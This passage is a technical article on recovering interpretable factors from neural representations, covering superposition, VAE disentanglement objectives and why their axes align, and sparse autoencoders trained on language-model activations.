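# Recovering discrete interpretable factors from continuous neural representation spaces

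## What recovering factors from a representation means

A neural network converts each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of real numbers and computes its output from that list. The list is called the network's representation of the input or, in language models, an activation vector. Photographs of a red car and a blue car produce different lists, so colour affects the numbers, but it rarely corresponds to a single number. Recovering factors from a representation means rewriting the list so that each part tracks one property of the input, usually without specifying the properties in advance.

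Two research traditions work on this problem. Researchers in the first train image models, mainly variational autoencoders (models that compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it from them), in the hope that each number will track one property, which they expect to help later learning. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, conjectured that a learning algorithm's success depends so heavily on its representation because some representations hide the explanatory factors behind the data more than others. Researchers in the second tradition decompose the activation vectors of large language models already trained for other purposes, to find out how the models work. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds an activation vector from a few active entries out of a very large set.

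The literature has many names for what these methods try to recover. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) lists sources, factors of variation, latent variables, features and concepts as roughly equivalent, but factors, features and latents are worth distinguishing. A factor is a property that varies in the data and helps to generate it, such as the colour of an object in a picture. A feature is a property that a trained network supposedly represents internally, whether or not any method has found it. A latent is one coordinate of a learned code. We can compute its value for any input, but whether it matches a factor or a feature is an open question.

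### Why single coordinates mix properties

Suppose a network records the colour c and the size s of a drawn object in two numbers, x and y, where c runs from 0 (blue) to 1 (red) and s from 0 (small) to 1 (large). The most convenient arrangement would be x = c and y = s. Factors that lie along single coordinates in this way are axis-aligned. But the network might equally well add colour along the diagonal that points up and to the right, and size along the diagonal that points up and to the left. Then

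x = (c − s)/√2 and y = (c + s)/√2.

A redder object now has a higher x and a higher y, and a larger object has a lower x and a higher y. A small blue object and a large red one both give x = 0, so someone who saw only x would struggle to say what it measures. The network has still lost no information, since c = (x + y)/√2 and s = (y − x)/√2. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same 45-degree turn in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to argue that mixed responses can be an artefact of the coordinate system.

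Training can produce features that lie diagonal to the coordinate axes, often because nothing rules them out. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observe that multiplying a set of word vectors by any invertible matrix, and the weights that come next by its inverse, gives an identical model with entirely different coordinates. The same freedom exists in the residual stream of a language model, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. Other layers apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with the coordinates. Researchers reserve the word "neuron" for the coordinates in these layers. Many neurons are still polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties, and Elhage and colleagues found that monosemantic neurons, which respond to one, are rare in large language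 models.

### More features than dimensions

Turning the axes solves the colour-and-size puzzle because there are two properties and two dimensions. It cannot work under superposition, where a network stores more features than its representation has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly.

Two features can be stored in a single number and still be recovered. Let h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature independently equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A decoder can treat a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. It fails only when both features are present and cancel, which happens with probability p². Shi and colleagues calculate that this decoder explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% when p is 0.01. The best linear decoder explains half, however rare the features are. Accurate recovery therefore requires sparse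 features, meaning ones absent from most inputs, and a nonlinear step to remove the interference between them.

Small networks can learn on their own to represent more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained one to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger spaces have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

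Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence of superposition, since a rotation alone can produce them, as with colour and size. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) also distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which it treats as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons. A code with as many latents as dimensions is enough to recover factors that have only been rotated, but recovering factors in superposition requires more latents than dimensions.

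Both pictures assume that a feature is a direction. The linear representation hypothesis is that assumption made general: the activation is approximately a weighted sum,

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … ,

in which each w is the fixed direction of one feature and each ρ(x) measures how strongly that feature is present in the input x. The features themselves may be very complicated functions of the input; only the step from features to activation is linear. Its best-known support is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

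The linear representation hypothesis is less well established than its popularity suggests. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) found two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, a large share of which assume the hypothesis to justify linear tools. They distinguish a strong version (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong version already has counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, while the weak version is nearly impossible to refute. Whether features look linear also depends on how one defines them. The survey cites an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A linear classifier predicted whether a piece was black or white with 62–75% accuracy, but predicted whether it belonged to the player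 to move or the opponent with 99% accuracy.

### Two senses of "discrete"

Calling factors discrete can mean that they are separate items, such as hue, width and horizontal position, each of which may still vary smoothly. It can also mean that a factor's values are separate, with nothing in between, as when an object is either a square or a heart.

Research on images mostly aims to recover a countable list of factors. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) compared six standard methods, all of which used ten real-valued latents, even though some factors in the pictures, such as shape, are categorical. Bengio and colleagues had pointed out that examples of different object classes tend to lie in separate regions with few examples between them, and a smooth latent has no natural way to represent such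 a gap.

Researchers who train sparse dictionaries also look for a countable list, though a far longer one. Their latents are somewhat discrete in the other sense too, because each is exactly zero for most inputs and takes a graded value for the rest. A latent therefore shows both whether something is present and how much of it there is. Klindt and colleagues simplify this to presence or absence in an example where the 42nd entry of the code is 1 if the picture contains an elephant and 0 if it does not.

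The recovery method can also produce discrete values from a continuous factor. In *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors*, Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2023) treat the true factor as continuous and recover only which bin its value falls into. For example, cuts at 0.5 and 2 divide a factor that ranges from 0 to 4 into three bins, labelled 0, 1 and 2. They state that their result does not concern factors whose true values are discrete.

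### Where the idea came from

The problem is older than both traditions. In 1989 Horace Barlow and two co-workers looked for factorial codes, which keep all the information in the input while making the components of the code statistically independent. Jürgen Schmidhuber recast the search in 1992 as a contest in which each detector is trained to be unpredictable from the others. Independent component analysis has a related aim, for signals that mix independent sources, and its theory is firm for linear mixtures but in general doesn't extend to nonlinear ones. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparsity instead of independence as the criterion, coding natural images with features that are zero most of the time. A 2013 review by Bengio and colleagues made "disentangling" the factors of variation an explicit goal, and the work on variational autoencoders followed from it. Sparse coding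 was also applied to language. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Faruqui and colleagues in which people picked out the word that did not belong in a group. They succeeded 57% of the time with groups from ordinary word vectors and 71% with groups from sparse versions. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues proposed sparse coding as one way to undo superposition in a trained network, and Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published an early attempt with sparse autoencoders. Two groups reported interpretable latents from language models in 2023, and in 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models.

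### Known factors and unknown features

The two traditions differ most in whether researchers can check the recovered factors against the true ones. Image researchers work largely with pictures that a program generated from known factors. In the dSprites dataset, each picture shows one white shape on a black background, and a few factors, including position, shape and size, determine every pixel. (Locatello and colleagues also made harder variants, including one with patches of Munch's *The Scream* behind the shape.) Because researchers know the true factors, they can vary the size, hold everything else fixed, and see which latents change.

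Under such a test, a code is "disentangled" if each latent responds to only one factor. The exact definition varies. Locatello and colleagues note that no formal definition is generally accepted, and describe the intuition that changing one factor should change one latent. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) instead requires that each latent carry information about at most one factor, which allows three latents to encode size as long as none of them encodes anything else.

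Disentangled factors need not be statistically independent, although the older work on factorial codes suggests they should be. Everyday factors are correlated. Bananas tend to be yellow and camels tend to stand on sand, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues remark, and a method that requires independent latents would have to split such data unnaturally. Marconato and colleagues require only that the factors could be changed separately, as when someone paints a banana blue without altering its shape.

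Nobody has a true list of the factors that a language model represents. Elhage and colleagues give this as the reason for studying toy networks, in which they chose the features themselves. They also could not settle on a definition of a feature. Defining it as any function of the input is too broad, since "cat plus car" would then count as much as "cat" does. They preferred to define a feature as a property that would reliably have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network, and conceded that this is slightly circular. A sparse autoencoder trained on a real model returns thousands of candidate features. Without a true list to check them against, researchers must judge them indirectly, for instance by how well a description in words predicts when a latent is active.

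### What "interpretable" adds

Separating the factors does not by itself make them understandable. Klindt and colleagues call a factor interpretable if a person could predict how changing it would affect the input, so their definition already depends on a person. Marconato and colleagues include that person in their mathematical model, which contains the factors that generated the data, the machine's representation, and the concepts of a particular human observer. These three can differ. For example, the biological processes that make an apple look ripe are true causes of the picture, but most people have no concept of them and use "redness" instead. Concepts also depend on the observer, since a doctor can work with the word "intraepithelial" but a patient usually cannot.

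On this account, a representation is interpretable if the observer can carry names over from their own concepts to the latents. Given a knob for each factor they understand and a display of the latents, the observer could turn the size knob, see which latent moves, and call that latent "size". For this to work, each latent must depend on a single factor, which Marconato and colleagues prove is equivalent to disentanglement. The latent must also either always rise or always fall as the factor increases. Otherwise, a latent could depend on size alone but place huge objects between small and medium ones, making the representation hard to interpret even though it is disentangled.

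Requiring steady change is cautious, and it suits size better than shape, since shapes have no natural order. The broader lesson that a match with human concepts needs its own check seems right, and it applies even when people supply the names during training. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a model learns from labelled dSprites pictures to encode shape and size, with the object always in the centre. Later the objects move towards two opposite corners. A classifier given only the "shape" and "size" latents can then predict, better than chance, which corner an object is near, so those latents also carry information about position.

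The opposite failure is also possible, where a method recovers a feature exactly but nobody at first has a name for it. Elhage and colleagues decline to define features as the properties that humans understand. They give the example of AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, which may rely on some chemical structure that no chemist has yet described.

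## How variational autoencoders are trained to separate factors, and why their axes sometimes match them

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks trained together. The encoder converts an image into a probability distribution over a short list of latent variables, or latents, and the decoder converts a sample from that distribution back into an image. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced the design in 2014 to model and generate data, not to separate factors. In 2017 and 2018, several groups changed the training objective to make each latent follow one factor, and in many trained models some latents did. This needs explaining because the standard objective, as usually written, has the same value however the latent axes are rotated.

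### The two terms of the objective

For an image x, the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for each latent j. It then draws zⱼ from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, separately for each latent, so the noise in one latent is uncorrelated with the noise in another. In matrix terms, the noise has a diagonal covariance. Training maximises the average over all images of

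E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over the latents z for the image x, and p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the image given the sampled latents. The prior p(z) is fixed and is almost always the standard normal, in which the latents are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The whole expression is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the image.

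The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. If the decoder assumes normal noise of a fixed size on every pixel, this term is just the negative squared error, apart from constants. The second term is a KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. For normal distributions it has a simple formula:

KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1).

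A latent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image adds nothing to this sum, but it carries no information. A latent that places an image at μ = 1 with σ = 0.1 adds about 2.3. Nearly all of that comes from the logarithm, so most of the penalty for using a latent comes from making it precise.

Trained models tend to divide their latents into active ones, which have little noise, and passive ones, which are nearly pure noise and are ignored by the decoder. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, call this the polarized regime. For each active latent, the noise variance σⱼ² is then negligible beside −log σⱼ², so it can be dropped from the KL term. On the five datasets they tried, this simplified KL stayed within 3% of the true value for at least the last 90% of training.

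### Where total correlation appears

The KL term compares one image's code with the prior. Averaging it over the dataset shows how it affects the code as a whole. Let q(z) be the distribution of codes that results from picking an image at random and encoding it. This is the aggregated posterior. Multiplying and dividing by q(z) inside the logarithm gives

average KL = E[log q(z|x)/q(z)] + E[log q(z)/p(z)] = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

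The first part, I(x; z), is the mutual information between images and codes, or how much a code reveals about which image produced it. The second measures how far the codes, taken together, are from the prior. Because the prior treats the latents as independent, the same trick works again, this time with the product of the separate distributions q(zⱼ):

KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) = KL(q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

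The first term on the right is the total correlation, which is zero exactly when the latents are statistically independent. For two standard normal latents with correlation r, it equals −½ log(1 − r²), which is 0 when r = 0 and about 0.51 when r = 0.8. The remaining sum measures how far each latent, taken alone, is from a standard normal.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) used this three-part split in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* to argue that stronger KL penalties help to separate factors because they penalise total correlation more. An ordinary VAE already penalises all three parts equally, and the methods of 2017 and 2018 differ mostly in which part they penalise more.

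### What the six methods penalise

The earliest and simplest is β-VAE, which Irina Higgins and colleagues published in 2017. It multiplies the whole KL term by a constant β greater than 1:

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Raising β increases the pressure towards independent latents, but it also increases the penalty on mutual information between the image and the latents. The decoder needs that information to rebuild the image, so a high β tends to produce blurry pictures.

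AnnealedVAE relaxes the restriction as training proceeds. Burgess and colleagues described it in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018). Its objective is

E[log p(x|z)] − γ |KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − C|,

where γ is a large constant and the target C starts at zero and grows. At first the code can hold very little, so the model does best by encoding whatever most improves the reconstruction. As C grows, further latents can become active and add detail.

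Kim and Mnih, who introduced FactorVAE in *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), argued that penalising mutual information more than an ordinary VAE does may be neither necessary nor desirable. FactorVAE keeps the ordinary objective and subtracts an extra penalty on total correlation alone:

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − γ KL(q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ)).

Computing q(z) exactly at every step would be far too slow, because it is a mixture of as many normal distributions as there are training images. Kim and Mnih instead take a batch of codes and shuffle the values of each latent among the images, using a different shuffle for each latent. This preserves each latent's distribution but removes any dependence between latents. A second network, the discriminator, learns to estimate the probability D(z) that a code is genuine and not shuffled. The average of log[D(z)/(1 − D(z))] over genuine codes then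 estimates the total correlation. If the latents are already independent, the discriminator can do no better than D = ½, and the estimate is zero.

β-TCVAE, which Chen and colleagues developed independently, has an equivalent objective but needs no discriminator:

E[log p(x|z)] − I(x; z) − β KL(q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ)) − Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

Setting β = 1 + γ turns this into the FactorVAE objective. To estimate the density of a code, β-TCVAE uses only the M images in the current batch out of the N in the dataset:

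log q(z) ≈ log[(1/NM) Σₖ q(z|xₖ)].

Applying the same calculation to each latent separately gives the other density needed for total correlation. This estimate is biased, but it doesn't require training another network. According to *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (2022), Chen and colleagues tried different weights on all three parts of the KL term and got the best results by raising only the weight on total correlation.

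DIP-VAE, which Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan proposed in 2017, has a simpler target. It adds a penalty on the covariance matrix of the latents,

λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Covᵢⱼ² + λ₂ Σᵢ (Covᵢᵢ − 1)²,

which is zero when the latents are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The method has two versions, which bring the number of methods to six. DIP-VAE-I applies the penalty to the encoder's means, and DIP-VAE-II applies it to the sampled latents. Covariances are easy to compute from a batch, but they miss some kinds of dependence. If one latent is a standard normal number u and another is (u² − 1)/√2, their covariance is zero even though the first completely determines the second.

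### Why independence does not fix the axes

A code with one latent for colour and one for size can be rotated by 45 degrees, as in the earlier example, without changing the reconstructions, as long as the decoder undoes the rotation before it draws the picture. The KL term also stays the same, because the density of a standard normal depends only on the distance from the origin, which rotation preserves. Rolínek and colleagues prove that neither the exact log-probability of the data nor its lower bound changes, provided the encoder's distributions can rotate along with the code. Locatello and colleagues extended this kind of argument into a general impossibility theorem for learning without labels.

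Penalising total correlation does not solve the problem either. If the codes follow the prior, they are independent standard normals and remain so after any rotation, so total correlation is zero for both the aligned code and the rotated one. Total correlation can distinguish the two when the codes are not normal. For example, two independent latents that are uniform between 0 and 1 become dependent after a 45-degree rotation. But the rest of the KL term pushes the codes towards the normal distribution, where this difference disappears. *Disentangling by Factorising* itself states that low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for meaningful disentangling.

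### How diagonal noise can fix them

The encoder's noise forms a cloud around each code, usually wider along some axes than others. Rotating the code by 45 degrees tilts this cloud and makes the noise correlated across axes, which a diagonal covariance rules out. A real VAE therefore cannot rotate its code freely. Burgess and colleagues had suspected that the diagonal covariance caused the alignment, and Rolínek and colleagues worked out a mechanism. The "accident" in their title refers to their assumption that people had adopted diagonal noise mainly for computational convenience.

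The mechanism depends on the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix J whose columns show how the picture changes when each latent moves slightly. Noise ε in the code shifts the picture by about Jε. Because the noise in different latents is uncorrelated, the resulting squared error is on average

E‖Jε‖² = Σⱼ ‖cⱼ‖² σⱼ²,

where cⱼ is the j-th column of J. The model could reduce this error by shrinking every σⱼ, but the KL term makes precision expensive. For active latents, a fixed KL cost amounts to a fixed product of the σⱼ, so the question is how to distribute a limited amount of precision. The error is smallest when ‖cⱼ‖σⱼ is the same for every latent, which gives the most precision to the latents that change the picture most.

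After that choice, the error depends only on the product of the column lengths. Rotating the code changes those lengths but not the area (or volume) that the columns span. The product of the lengths equals that area if the columns are perpendicular and exceeds it otherwise. The error is therefore smallest when the columns are perpendicular, meaning that small changes to different latents move the picture in perpendicular directions.

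A linear decoder with two latents shows the size of the effect. Let x = Wz with

x₁ = 3z₁ and x₂ = z₂,

so that W stretches the code by 3 in one direction and by 1 in the other. These stretches are its singular values. Fix the noise budget at σ₁σ₂ = 0.03. The noise error is 9σ₁² + σ₂², and the best choice, σ₁ = 0.1 and σ₂ = 0.3, makes it 0.18. Now rotate the code by 45 degrees. Both columns have squared length 5, so the error becomes 5σ₁² + 5σ₂². The best choice is σ₁² = σ₂² = 0.03, which makes it 0.30. The two codes contain the same information and have the same approximate KL cost, yet noise damages the rotated one about 67% more. Intermediate angles fall in between, so training can reduce the error gradually by turning the code back towards the axes.

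With two equal singular values, the preference disappears. If both are 3, the columns remain perpendicular and of length 3 at every angle, and the smallest possible error is always 0.54. Rolínek and colleagues observed this when they placed points from a square into three-dimensional space and trained a linear β-VAE to recover the square's two sides. When both sides had the same scale, repeated runs produced arbitrary rotations, with an average disentanglement score of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stretching one side by a factor of 1.2 raised the score to 0.76, and a factor of 1.5 raised it to 0.98.

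Principal component analysis (PCA) behaves in the same way. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. If two directions tie, any perpendicular pair in the plane they span works equally well. A VAE with a linear decoder recovers these principal directions. With a nonlinear decoder, the Jacobian changes from point to point, so the latents tend to follow local principal directions, the directions in which pictures similar to a given one vary most.

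These directions need not match the intended factors. Suppose colour c and size s are independent standard normals, and that colour moves the picture along (3, 1)/√2 while size moves it along (−3, 1)/√2. Then x₁ = 3(c − s)/√2 and x₂ = (c + s)/√2. The singular values are again 3 and 1, so training will align the VAE's latents with (c − s)/√2 and (c + s)/√2, the same mixed coordinates that made colour and size hard to read earlier. The mechanism recovers factors only when their effects on the picture are close to perpendicular and differ in strength.

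To test whether the diagonal covariance matters, Rolínek and colleagues compared the usual β-VAE with one whose encoder could produce tilted noise. On dSprites, the usual version had an average disentanglement score of 0.33, compared with 0.12 for the tilted-noise version and 0.09 for a plain autoencoder, which has no noise. The usual version's Jacobian columns were also much closer to perpendicular. This is good evidence that diagonal noise matters, although 0.33 is far from complete separation. The accompanying theorem falls short of proving that VAEs disentangle, because it assumes the polarized regime and optimises the noise and the rotation freely at each image, whereas a real network has to produce both with one set of weights for all images.

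### What happens when the variance no longer matches the factors

If VAEs follow the directions of greatest local variation, their success at separating factors depends on the dataset. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) tested this by slightly altering the pictures in dSprites and Shapes3D while keeping the factors intact. Shapes3D is a set of computer-drawn rooms with a coloured object in each.

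The researchers first trained β-VAE several times on the original pictures and kept the most and least disentangled models. Both kinds could rebuild the pictures, but the least disentangled models on Shapes3D consistently mixed the factors, with two latents together encoding wall colour as the angle around the origin and room orientation as the distance from it. Another network received the true factors of each picture and generated a faint pattern to add to it. This network learned patterns that made the pictures easier to rebuild from the mixed code and harder to rebuild from the separated one. The patterns could change each pixel by at most 0.1 on dSprites and 0.175 on Shapes3D. As a control, the researchers added random noise of the same maximum size to the original pictures.

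They then trained new models on each version, with ten random seeds per setting. The table gives the average mutual information gap, a score that is high when one latent carries much more information about a factor than any other latent.

| Method | dSprites: original | altered | noise | Shapes3D: original | altered | noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
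| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On Shapes3D, β-VAE lost most of its separation on the altered pictures, while random noise did not lower its score. SlowVAE's score also fell sharply, even though it learns from sequences of pictures and there is a proof that its factors are identifiable. Zietlow and colleagues conclude that in practice it still relied on the variance structure. Permutation contrastive learning (PCL), which also uses the order of pictures in time but is not a VAE, scored almost the same as before, so the factors were still recoverable from the altered pictures.

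The dSprites results are weaker. Random noise also lowered the scores of β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, and it hurt FactorVAE more than the targeted patterns did. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that the pictures vary so little that noise hides the less prominent factors, such as orientation. Other scores also show a smaller effect on Shapes3D. β-VAE's score on a measure called DCI fell from 0.73 to 0.43 on the altered pictures, and to 0.56 with random noise.

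Retuning the methods did not restore their original performance. Much stronger regularisation recovered some of it, but only once the models had begun to shut down so many latents that too few remained to represent all the factors.

The experiment was designed to find harmful patterns, so it does not measure how often they occur in ordinary data. It does show that a high score on a standard dataset can depend on how the pictures happen to vary. Zietlow and colleagues say it is an open question whether photographs have the same convenient structure.

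### When the decoder's factors are unique

Perpendicular columns explain why a VAE might learn certain axes, but do not show that those axes are the only correct ones. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2026) gives conditions under which they are. The "pushforward" is the distribution of pictures produced by drawing codes from the prior and passing them through the decoder, without adding pixel noise. Allen calls the decoder disentangled if this distribution is a product of independent one-dimensional distributions, each controlled by a single latent.

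For smooth decoders that never map two codes to the same picture, this definition is equivalent to two conditions. The first is that the columns of the Jacobian are perpendicular. The second is that the length of each column depends only on its own latent. To see why both matter, call the column lengths s₁, s₂ and so on. When the columns are perpendicular, the density of a decoded picture is

p(z₁)/s₁ × p(z₂)/s₂ × … ,

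because stretching the code spreads its probability over a larger region. If s₁ changed with z₂, the first factor in this product would depend on two latents. In the linear example the lengths are always 3 and 1, so the picture's distribution is the product of a normal with standard deviation 3 and a normal with standard deviation 1.

The second condition in Allen's definition excludes some codes that would ordinarily count as disentangled. Moving a large square sideways changes more pixels than moving a small square by the same amount, because the large square has longer edges. The length of the column for position therefore depends on size, even though most people would regard size and position as separate factors.

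Allen connects these conditions to VAEs through an exact version of the earlier argument. If the encoder could use any normal distribution, its best covariance Σ for an image would satisfy

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βτ²) E[JᵀJ − R],

where τ² is the variance of the pixel noise and R collects terms that depend on the decoder's curvature. The off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ are zero exactly when the columns of J are perpendicular. A diagonal encoder can match the best covariance only if the right-hand side is diagonal too.

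In the linear example, the decoder has no curvature. With β and τ² both equal to 1, the right-hand side is diagonal, with entries 10 and 2. After a 45-degree rotation, its diagonal entries are both 6 and its off-diagonal entries are −4. A diagonal encoder cannot reproduce those correlations, and even the best one lowers the objective by ½ log(36/20), or about 0.29 per image. For a nonlinear decoder, the equation constrains only an average over the encoder's noise, and off-diagonal entries in JᵀJ and R can cancel. Training therefore encourages Allen's two conditions but does not guarantee them, which may be why VAEs disentangle inconsistently.

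The equation also suggests why β matters. Raising β is equivalent to multiplying the assumed pixel-noise variance by β. This weakens the penalty on blurry reconstructions and widens the encoder's noise clouds, so the pressure towards perpendicular columns covers more of the code. In Allen's experiments on dSprites, disentanglement and the diagonality of these terms both broadly rose with β for diagonal encoders, but showed no clear trend for non-diagonal ones. Lowering β from 1 to 0.001 during training, similar to how AnnealedVAE loosens its restriction over time, gave sharp pictures and well-separated latents.

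An earlier attempt to make this link rigorous may have failed. In 2022, Reizinger and colleagues published a proof of an approximate relationship between the VAE objective and the decoder's Jacobian, but Allen reports several errors in it. One step requires that the difference between two squared lengths never exceed the squared length of the difference. This is false for the numbers 3 and 2, since 3² − 2² = 5 but (3 − 2)² = 1.

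Allen's main identifiability theorem concerns data that a smooth generator produced from independent standard normal factors. It assumes that the true generator and the learned decoder both satisfy the two conditions and produce the same distribution of pictures. It also assumes that, at almost every point, the log-density of the pictures curves by a different amount along each factor's direction. Under these assumptions, the decoder recovers the true factors, except that their order and signs may differ. In the linear case, the curvature requirement means that the singular values must differ, which is why 3 and 1 work but 3 and 3 do not.

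Allen's argument depends heavily on the assumption about the true generator, which nobody can check without already knowing the factors. Pictures in which an object's size changes the effect of moving it appear to violate this assumption. Allen also takes the true factors to be the independent components of the picture distribution, not the variables used to write the generator. In the example where colour and size move the picture along (3, 1) and (−3, 1), the theorem for linear VAEs identifies the components (c − s)/√2 and (c + s)/√2. Allen regards the original coordinates as immaterial because any rotation of them would produce exactly the same data. Learning one latent for colour and another for size would require information that the pictures alone do not contain.

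## How sparse dictionaries are trained on language model activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, shallow network that researchers train on the recorded activations of a finished language model, without changing the model's weights. A VAE, by contrast, learns a representation and its latents together. Because of superposition, an SAE needs more latents than the activations have dimensions. It could therefore reconstruct the same activations in endless ways, and the result depends heavily on how training enforces sparsity.

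### Recording the activations

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an activation vector for every token at every layer. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream. Researchers usually record the attention output, the MLP output, or the residual stream after both, and train a separate dictionary for each recording location in each layer.

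*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes how a Google DeepMind team trained sparse dictionaries on activations from Gemma 2, a family of open-weight language models. The team ran text through the models and collected the activation vector at each token, leaving out padding and the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. They trained dictionaries of about 16,000 latents on vectors from 4 billion tokens, dictionaries of about a million latents on 16 billion, and the sizes in between on 8 billion. They shuffled the vectors in blocks of about a million and divided them by a constant so that their average squared length was 1. Without this scaling, the same training settings would not work for every layer, because typical vector lengths differ between layers by orders of magnitude.

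Activations for eight billion tokens, recorded at one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, fill about 100 tebibytes, and the whole project saved about 20 pebibytes. Even so, the team estimated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs less than a tenth as much as recomputing them.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) made sparse dictionaries for the chat versions of the Gemma 3 models by further training the ones they had made for the base models. For this training, they recorded the chat models' activations on user prompts from public datasets and on the models' own replies.

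### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let h be an activation vector with n entries. The encoder turns it into a code z with M latents, where M is much larger than n, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation ĥ:

a = Wh + b, z = σ(a), ĥ = Dz + c.

W and D are matrices, b and c are constant vectors, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The simplest choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of D are the atoms d₁, d₂ and so on, so the reconstruction is

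ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … ,

which is the weighted sum of the linear representation hypothesis, with learned atoms in place of the unknown feature directions. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z),

where S measures how far the code is from sparse and λ sets how much that matters. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

Older sparse coding methods have a dictionary but no encoder. They search for the best code separately for each input. This is too slow for modern language models (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). An SAE's encoder predicts the code in one step, but less accurately.

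Lieberum and colleagues trained on 4,096 vectors at a time, so 8 billion tokens amount to about two million steps. They started W as the transpose of D, so each latent initially measured how far the activation pointed along its own atom, and then let the two matrices change independently. They also raised λ gradually from zero over the first 10,000 steps. A strong penalty at the start can stop latents from activating before they become useful, and a latent that never activates gets little or no signal to change. Barez and colleagues report that such dead latents can make up 10–50% of a poorly tuned dictionary. One remedy is to reset them using inputs that the SAE rebuilds badly. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), which covers Alibaba's Qwen models, instead describes a small extra loss term that left almost none of its dictionaries with a noticeable share of dead latents.

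The last step is to find out what each latent responds to. Researchers usually collect the passages that activate a latent most strongly and ask a language model to describe what those passages have in common. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) did this for 36,864 latents from the small model SmolLM2, using the top 16 passages for each.

### Three atoms in a plane

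A small example shows both what the encoder can do and where it fails. Take three atoms of length 1 in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

Any two of the decoder vectors dᵢ have a dot product of −½. The encoder uses the same vectors (tied weights), with ReLU and no bias terms, so zᵢ = ReLU(dᵢ·h).

For the input 2d₁, the three dot products are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which leaves the code (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 2d₁. The reconstruction is exact even though three atoms share two dimensions, because the input contains only one atom and ReLU removes its interference with the other two.

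For the input d₁ + d₂, the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of the correct (1, 1, 0), and the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. The encoder activates the right latents, but each atom's presence in the input lowers the other's activation.

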